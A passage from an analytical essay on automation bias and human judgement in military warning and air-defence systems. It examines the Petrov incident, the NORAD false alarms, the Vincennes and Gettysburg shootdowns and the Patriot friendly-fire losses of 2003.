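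Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the satellite system and helped write its operating instructions. He took charge of a shift only occasionally. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported an attack. This cannot be tested, but if Petrov was right, most of the people in the room in 1983 may have been inclined to defer to the machine, as Horowitz fears a future Petrov would.

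He had to decide in poor conditions. He was a few hours into a night shift, with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and his staff were waiting. Relations with the United States were also unusually bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Nobody measured how tired he was, so his case is weak evidence about fatigue.

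### How close was a Soviet launch?

Petrov is often called the man who saved the world, and many accounts, including The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), say that one officer's doubts prevented a Soviet launch. The declassified document is a 1990 report by a presidential advisory board, which found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The report, which focuses mainly on a NATO exercise that November, is good evidence that Soviet leaders were frightened, but it does not establish how they would have responded to a warning of five missiles.

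It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his statement that he broke protocol by not passing the alert to Moscow. He told the BBC that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Both can be true if protocol required him to report an attack and he reported a malfunction instead. By some accounts, though, the computer had already sent its warning to the General Staff automatically. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, and his contribution was to advise them to ignore it.

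When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on data from a single system. It said that radars and intelligence reports would have had to confirm the attack. The objection is serious, although Russia has an obvious interest in making it. If Petrov had reported an attack, the radars would have shown no missiles some minutes later, but a nervous leadership might not have waited for them. The evidence shows at most that Petrov removed one possible cause of a launch, and that several other people would still have had to make mistakes before anyone fired.

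### Do people catch machine errors?

Brown thought that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because the system had let human judgment "override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater reached the same view of June 1980, concluding that people had correctly evaluated false information produced by the electronics. This is a fair description of what happened, since in all three episodes a machine showed an attack and people did not believe it.

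The American officers recognized the warnings as false largely because they had independent evidence. The false data entered the system after the sensors, so officers could check readings directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. If the error had begun in a sensor, every screen might have shown the same false attack.

This had nearly happened in the Mount Hebo false alarm of October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar had reported a missile launch "with high confidence". He wrote that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a higher-level call to Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. The officers considered the call but did not start it at once. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

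People helped that night, as in Petrov's bunker, by hesitating to follow the rules, whereas in June 1980 they followed the rules and bomber crews twice started their engines because of false warnings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and whether controllers were trained to weigh a checklist against their own judgment. They also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data, which cannot be determined from the false alarms.

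The record from 1979 and 1980 is limited evidence that officers can reliably recognize false warnings. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. If all 147 cases had been equally difficult, a record without a serious mistake would suggest, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 2%. But most of them were presumably easy, and four successes in four difficult cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 53%. Because none of the 147 was an attack, a crew that dismissed every alarm without checking it would also have made no mistakes.

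The list of alarms is incomplete. NORAD officials told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012. The documents that the Archive posted in 2022 in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* include Odom's memo on the Mount Hebo alarm.

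Judging the danger from surviving cases is also a problem. Suppose that each serious false alarm had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war. Ten of them would pass without a war about 60% of the time, and anyone looking back would find that people had caught the error every time. Even if the chance were 20%, all ten would pass without a war about 11% of the time. The lack of a nuclear war is therefore some evidence that false alarms were not extremely dangerous, but it cannot show that they were safe. It is even weaker evidence if a war would have left few people to study the record.

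Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear accidents the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the circumstances were lucky, because officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. He also thinks defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system had design problems.

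These incidents do not justify replacing the crews. The 1979 alarm came from testing and the 6 March alarm from a misplaced switch, and a more automated system would still need people to test and connect it. Without a crew to assess the warnings, mistakes in that work would be harder to catch.

### What changed afterwards

After 1979 the Air Force spent $16 million on building the separate test centre that NORAD had been unable to get funded. Officials also reviewed the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft, and no NORAD fighters took off in June 1980.

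The June alarms led to larger changes. NORAD changed the format of its line-test messages so that they could not be mistaken for an attack, and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them. It also installed a display so that its staff could now see what they were sending to everyone else. The command centres kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display at once. The National Security Archive's fact sheet on the 3 June alarm calls this line "Voice Tell".

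The most important change for operators was at Strategic Air Command. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under the new rules, he normally had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before doing so. Budura's chronology describes a stricter version, in which the command would not raise its alert until NORAD had expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors had confirmed it. This made an independent check part of the procedure, but it would also slow the bombers' start in a real attack.

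Soviet engineers rewrote the software meant to filter out reflected sunlight, and the Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit.

Brown also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored". In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD was still producing false alarms, and that its computers processed data differently from those at other commands. In June 1980 the mismatch between screens had been one of the best clues that the attack was false. If screens often disagreed for ordinary reasons, a mismatch would give officers less reason to doubt a warning.

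## Crew error on the cruisers Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

Unlike the officers who doubted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the crews of two American cruisers mistook aircraft that posed no threat for attackers. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea, and its two crew members ejected and survived. On both ships, Aegis tracked aircraft and guided missiles, and a person decided to fire.

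### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation of the Vincennes. His team could check the crew's memories against tapes recorded by the ship's computers.

At about 10:13 a.m. Iranian time, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It was 27 minutes late, and its normal route would take it almost over the ship. Aegis picked it up about 87 kilometres away, and the crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did other aircraft leaving Iran.

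A petty officer queried the airliner by IFF and received a reply in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. He looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. Soon afterwards he saw a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that he associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes contained no such reply from the airliner. His console queried whatever lay inside a small zone on the display, and he had to move that zone by hand to follow an aircraft. He had left the zone over the airport for about 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

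Word spread through the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the ship, that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer said that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The ship broadcast ten warnings, seven of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other three went out on a civilian distress frequency, but they were addressed to an unidentified aircraft and gave its ground speed, which differs from the airspeed on a pilot's instruments. The pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them.

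The gun battle was still going on at about 10:21 when the forward gun jammed, and Rogers ordered a hard turn to bring the rear gun to bear. The ship heeled over and loose equipment fell about the room. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire if the aircraft came within 37 kilometres, but when it did, he waited. Another petty officer began calling out, with growing urgency, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. At 10:24, when it was about 20 kilometres away, Rogers turned the firing key. Three minutes and 40 seconds had passed since he first heard of a possible threat, not much longer than a NORAD crew has to make its first report.

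| | What the computers recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II, from an F-14 |
| Altitude just before firing | About 12,000 feet | Below 8,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 700 km/h | About 830 km/h |

### Why the crew believed in a descent

Fogarty's team attributed much of the error to stress and to what it called "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, some of them unconsciously distorted later information to fit their expectation of an attack.

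The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. A year earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew never fired back. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes was already in a fight. An aircraft that approached without answering therefore looked like an attacker, although an airliner on its usual route would have looked much the same. The first report of an F-14 may also have anchored the crew's judgement, as in the Patriot experiments that Heller cites.

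Most of the people who believed the aircraft was an F-14 had heard so from one another, and the belief went back to one reading on one console, so their number was not much evidence that they were right. The crew of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with older equipment, saw the same aircraft climbing. The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, concluded that the aircraft was no threat, but he did not challenge the Vincennes before it fired.

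Later analysts suggested a less psychological explanation for the reported descent. The ships shared their tracks over a data network, which replaced the Vincennes's original track number for the airliner with the one the Sides had assigned. The old number then went to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. If an operator typed in the old number, he would have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. This cannot explain the supposed F-14 code, but it could explain how a competent operator got the altitude so wrong.

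The Navy was investigating itself, so its findings call for some caution. Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer in 1988, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. But the recorded altitude data contradicted both the Navy's own crew and the Pentagon's first public account, so it is hard to see the data as self-serving.

### Did Aegis identify the aircraft?

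Writers on automation draw opposite conclusions from the Vincennes case. Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting as an example of harm from a bias against automation. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and showed that it was climbing, but that the crew failed to recognise the information. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to question it.

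The investigation indicates that the Vincennes crew, not Aegis, identified the aircraft as a fighter. Aegis could measure the aircraft's position and movement and display an IFF reply, but its radar could not distinguish an Airbus from an F-14. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

Kahn and colleagues are right about the climb. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This is good evidence for Horowitz's view that people under pressure make errors a machine would avoid. It is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, because Aegis never advised Rogers to hold fire, and he listened to his crew because he thought they were telling him what Aegis showed.

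Part of the error did come from trusting equipment too much. The petty officer accepted the Mode II code without considering that his console might be querying a different aircraft. Kahn and colleagues note that the Navy favours human decisions over automatic ones, unlike the Army with its Patriot missiles, but a crew that prefers human decisions can still believe a misleading readout.

### The right number in the wrong place

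Critics of Aegis objected that it had recorded the climb without making it easy to see. The large screens in front of Rogers showed symbols for each aircraft and its course, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as digits on small displays at the consoles, with no arrow to show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. For an aircraft climbing at 2,400 feet a minute, the operator might see 11,600 and then, ten seconds later, 12,000. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to do while following several tracks in a gun battle.

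Fogarty found no equipment failure, but he and Crowe both recommended work on the displays, including a way to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe still thought the crew had acted reasonably on what they believed. A system can work as designed and still mislead its users if it leaves the most important calculation to them. A trend arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have saved the airliner, and it would have been much simpler than anything now called AI.

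### What the Navy learned about stress

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its psychologists and engineers studied teams in simulated combat information centres, often as ambiguous aircraft approached, and developed training and decision aids. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

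Stress-exposure training, one of its main methods, has three stages. Trainees first learn how stress affects attention and judgment. Next they practise coping skills, such as controlling their breathing, focusing on the task and deciding what to do first. Finally they use these skills in exercises that gradually add noise, time pressure and workload. The increase is gradual because a trainee who is overwhelmed on the first day may learn only that the task is frightening.

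The best numbers are for stress inoculation, an older method on which this training drew. Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of it in 1996 and found that it reduced people's anxiety about performing more than it improved their performance under stress. The correlations were about 0.51 and 0.30 respectively. The second figure means that training accounted for about 9% of the variation in performance (0.30 squared), a modest but useful effect. Most of the studies involved civilians, so they are an uncertain guide to how a warship's crew would do. In a later experiment, James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Salas found that the benefits carried over to a kind of stress that the trainees had not practised with, which is encouraging because no exercise can reproduce a real attack.

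Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained whole teams to notice when colleagues were overloaded and to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, while leaders gave short, regular summaries of the situation. The teams did better in simulated air defence than they had before the training, and better than teams without it. A summary could have helped on the Vincennes if it had led someone to say aloud that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and climbing, but it could also have more quickly spread the mistaken belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

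Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson dealt with that danger more directly. In their method, officers state the story that explains the evidence, then look for facts that don't fit it and assumptions it depends on. An officer might imagine that the aircraft has turned out not to be hostile and try to explain how. In their tests, training led officers to notice more of the conflicting evidence. The method takes time, so they also taught officers to judge whether waiting was safe. Rogers did wait while the aircraft closed from 37 to 20 kilometres, but nobody used the time to recheck its altitude independently.

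The programme's decision support system addressed the display problem. One window plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers could see whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against a possible identification, and the assumptions needed to believe it. In simulator tests, experienced officers with the system took more of the appropriate defensive actions on time and spent less effort asking one another to clarify the situation. Because the attackers were simulated, the tests cannot show how many mistaken shootings the system would prevent. But the system helped officers without telling them what to conclude, so they could still check the evidence themselves.

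### Gettysburg: an hour of returning fighters

The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. In that case, people trusted equipment that was not working.

The Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21 December the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen, who fired back with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. LaGrone, Shelbourne and Burchett (2025), in *Investigations Show Failures Behind Carrier Harry S. Truman Collision, Loss of 3 Super Hornets*, reconstruct what followed. Commanders had planned six defensive flights by fighters but ended up with 14 flights by 11 aircraft. At 1:40 a.m. the Gettysburg reported no hostile tracks nearby. For the next 40 minutes the remaining fighters received conflicting orders. An officer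 on the carrier then called them back, but not everyone in the group understood that order.

As the fighters returned, people in two key positions in the Gettysburg's combat information centre had just changed shifts. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had failed. The new watch did not know where the fighters were or that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. The fighters appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship missiles. According to LaGrone and colleagues, Captain Justin Hodges ordered two missiles fired without checking this by other means.

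The crew of the first fighter saw a missile leave the ship and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed within about 30 metres of another fighter. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the carrier group's staff reacted. At about 2:25 a.m. the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the Gettysburg was treating as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about the first minute, so a prompt order might have spared the second crew but probably not the first.

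### Fatigue, training, equipment and command

Fatigue is the least certain cause. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported that crew fatigue may have played a role. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a vaguer finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation. It was the middle of the night after hours of combat, but the two people in key positions had just started their shift. Investigators were much clearer about the role of fatigue in two other accidents on the same deployment, the carrier's collision with a merchant ship and the failure of a cable that stops landing aircraft.

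There is far more evidence about training. A shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Its crew took no part in planning the strike and did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of shared training first among the contributing causes, followed by a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means persistently speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. In the 1990s, TADMUS researchers were already teaching teams to volunteer information.

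Investigators also found serious equipment faults. The IFF sometimes displayed old data or failed to match its replies to the right tracks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems to contradict its own description of the IFF and radar problems. It may mean only that the missiles and launchers worked.

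The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they also wrote that he had lost awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the new watch that the aircraft were friendly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also blamed himself. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that a better assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

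### Would better automation have helped?

Better equipment would probably have prevented the Gettysburg shooting. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically sends a coded IFF query before any launch, and that the missile system will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. But three kinds of message, including IFF replies and aircraft's self-reported positions, could get stuck in the ship's software. When the reply got stuck, the crew lost their evidence that the aircraft was friendly, and the automatic check could not block the launch.

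Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy published its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. Some of his account does match the later investigation, and a senior officer confirmed that the Navy found the IFF software problem across the fleet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Crew members had some of the missing information. In Eyer's account, one operator received a correct IFF reply from the fighter before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar found the aircraft again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the fighter from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Hodges might have heard the report if the operator had shouted it instead.

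A fully automatic system with the same faulty data could have fired on the same aircraft, and sooner. Software that estimated the chance of a mistake would also have had to account for the IFF's unreliability. Suppose nine in ten aircraft or missiles approaching the carrier are friendly fighters coming home, and an enemy never gives a correct reply. If the IFF recognises 99 friendly aircraft in 100, a contact that gives no correct reply has about an 8% chance of being friendly. If faults reduce that to 60 in 100, the chance is 78%. The screen looks the same in both cases, but while it would be reasonable to treat the first contact as a likely enemy, firing on the second without another check would be reckless.

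The new watch thought they were in the first situation. Marine Corps Times reports that the investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that they faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This was automation bias, and it led to a commission error, although the machine had not recommended firing. It had displayed "unknown", and the crew themselves judged the contact to be a threat.

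The Navy's own guidance may have encouraged them to do so. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warned sailors that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but required them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Eyer describes a similar rule in 2024, when ships in a group under attack had to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. The rule makes sense against real missiles, since waiting can kill a ship's crew, but it becomes dangerous when a fault makes friendly aircraft look unidentified.

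A prominent automatic warning that the IFF was failing would have reached the new watch even if the old one forgot to mention it. Since the shooting, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. With the repairs, fewer friendly aircraft should appear as unknown. But crews could also become quicker to treat an unknown contact as hostile, so telling them when the equipment breaks down will be even more important.

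## Over-trust in the Patriot missile system in 2003

On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the mistake began in the software. The US Army's Patriot system labelled two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, its crews accepted the labels, and three airmen died. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his fighter.

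Patriot also did the job the Army sent it to do. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The task force estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million such observations, the system made a fatal error in about one in a million, yet two of its 11 targets were friendly aircraft.

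### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot crew has to identify each track and then decide whether to fire at it. Kahn and colleagues explain that a person or the computer can do either job. In manual identification, an operator labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and IFF reply. In automatic identification, the computer does this using the same kinds of data. In the semi-automatic firing mode, the computer ranks the threats but launches nothing until an operator approves. In the automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it.

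In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, recalls an engineer telling him that the contractor had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard. Safeguard was a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard, which would have fought only in a nuclear war, but not Patriot, which works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are easier to confuse. His main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence a decision to fire.

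### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

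Patriot's programmers defined an anti-radiation missile broadly enough to cover the many types available around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met the definition. The British board of inquiry thought the definition should have covered only the threat Iraq was known to pose. An encrypted IFF reply would also have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.

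The Patriot crew had few ways to check whether an aircraft was friendly. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

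They could also have waited, and the computer would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who believed a missile was heading for their radar, and the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The British summary does not name the firing mode. It uses "autonomous" to mean only that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The mode was probably semi-automatic, since the crew decided whether to engage and then launched the missile. That would fit Kahn and colleagues' statement that in some of the 2003 incidents a person approved firing at a wrongly identified track. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in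 "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 48 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, adds that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, which would mean nobody was at the screen to notice the error.

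Pilots had already become wary of Patriot, even though its own crews were instructed to trust it. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that several aircrews had to manoeuvre hard and make frantic radio calls to get a Patriot radar to break its lock.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The check failed on 2 April. Two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from a mission over Baghdad when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds later a second battery reported one too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the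 matching reports made the batteries and their command centre "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile.

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", which Hawley says meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it. The system fired within a few seconds. With no ballistic missile to find, an interceptor's seeker locked on to the leading F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

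Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the finding as an order to put the battery on "launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. If he is right, a step that commanders had added to make a person check again caused the launch, because the operator misunderstood what it did.

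This crew had more information to check than the crew that shot down the Tornado. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the Navy, reports that an E-3C radar aircraft was tracking both jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3C's. The operator gave the order without examining the data on the supposed missile, and had not been following the information that identified the jets as friendly.

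| | Tornado, 23 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's label | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Firing mode | Probably semi-automatic | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Last human action | Launching the missile | Ordering launchers to be ready |
| What the crew could have checked | Headquarters, through another battery's radio; whether the flight path changed | Data on the track; the E-3C's report of friendly jets |
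| Time available | About 60 seconds | A few seconds between the order and the launch |

An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the end, Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

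### What a person's approval was worth

In semi-automatic mode a person can veto every launch, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no basis for a veto. Patriot's software had already used the missing IFF reply when it classified the aircraft as a missile. The missing reply seemed to the crew to confirm that classification, but it was not independent evidence.

Suppose Patriot labels 100 tracks as missiles, but 20 are friendly aircraft with broken IFF. An operator who checks by sending another IFF query will get no replies and approve all 100 launches, including the 20 at friendly aircraft. A second operator can also see reports from a radar aircraft, which recognises 18 of the 20 as friendly and never mistakes a missile for a friend. This operator will shoot at only two of the aircraft. Both operators can refuse a launch, but the first has no evidence for doing so.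 Extra time would help the first operator only if it brought new evidence, such as a change in the track's flight path.

Before the F/A-18 was shot down, a second battery also reported a missile, and the crews believed this was new evidence. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened at Karbala, the two reports had the same cause, and the second should have added little to the crews' confidence.

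Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term applies only when evidence against the machine is available. They call the bias weak if the operator does not consult that evidence, and strong if the operator knows about it and follows the machine anyway. By this standard, the F/A-18 case looks like weak automation bias, provided the operator could have found the E-3C's report in time. The Tornado case is much less clear. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong label, but most of the excessive trust came from the people who had earlier written the broad definition and taught crews to act on it quickly.

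### How the Army came to trust Patriot

In studies that began in the late 1970s, Hawley and his colleagues found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched the system to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that complacency and unwarranted trust followed. The evidence for that trust was weak. Critics such as the physicist Theodore Postol soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Even a perfect record against Scuds would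 have been little evidence of how well the system could tell a Tornado from a missile. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

Over the same years the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Much of that training consisted of what the Army's postwar inquiry called "rote drills". Soldiers learned fixed procedures, and units considered them ready to join a crew once they could carry these out. Hawley thinks such training makes people brittle in the same way as the software, because they cope well only with situations that somebody has anticipated. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns any automated system into a fully automatic one in practice.

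The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on the threats in Iraq or on identifying false alarms. More hours of the same drills might have made the crew fire sooner.

There is less evidence of fatigue in these cases. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to find out. Ding writes that the researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of design decisions and warned against blaming operators too much. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens, but neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board's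 summary lists fatigue as a cause.

Hawley has a personal stake in this account. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army against its growing reliance on the automatic mode, and he says he "got nowhere". Because the shootings vindicated him, he may see a more direct link between the events of 1991 and 2003 than there was. But the British inquiry and the Army's 2002 guidance support his main points, and the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the training.

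### Better operators or better design?

A Defense Science Board task force identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Crews also operated Patriot largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, even though nearly everything in the sky was friendly. To fix this, the task force wanted operators to have more control, which would need changes to software, displays and training.

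Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference. With unreliable IFF, even an experienced crew would have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. He puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. The Army fixed the requirements early and left most testing with operators until the end, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. Testers had discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that, for newer weapons, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service.

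Ding's argument is strong for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could not easily have discovered the truth. It is weaker for the F/A-18, since CNA found that the operator had not looked at information that was available. Even in the Tornado's case, the Army could have told crews about a fault its testers already knew about. This would have cost much less than redesigning the software and might have persuaded a crew to wait a few more seconds.

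More human control would not have fully solved the problem either. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the main fighting of 2003 to friendly fire, and people caused most of those 19 without Patriot being involved. At Nasiriyah, American A-10 pilots repeatedly attacked a company of Marines after a controller told them there were no friendly forces in the area. At least ten Marines died. The pilots made every decision themselves, but like the Tornado's crew, they were acting on wrong information.

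### Comparing the Army with the Navy

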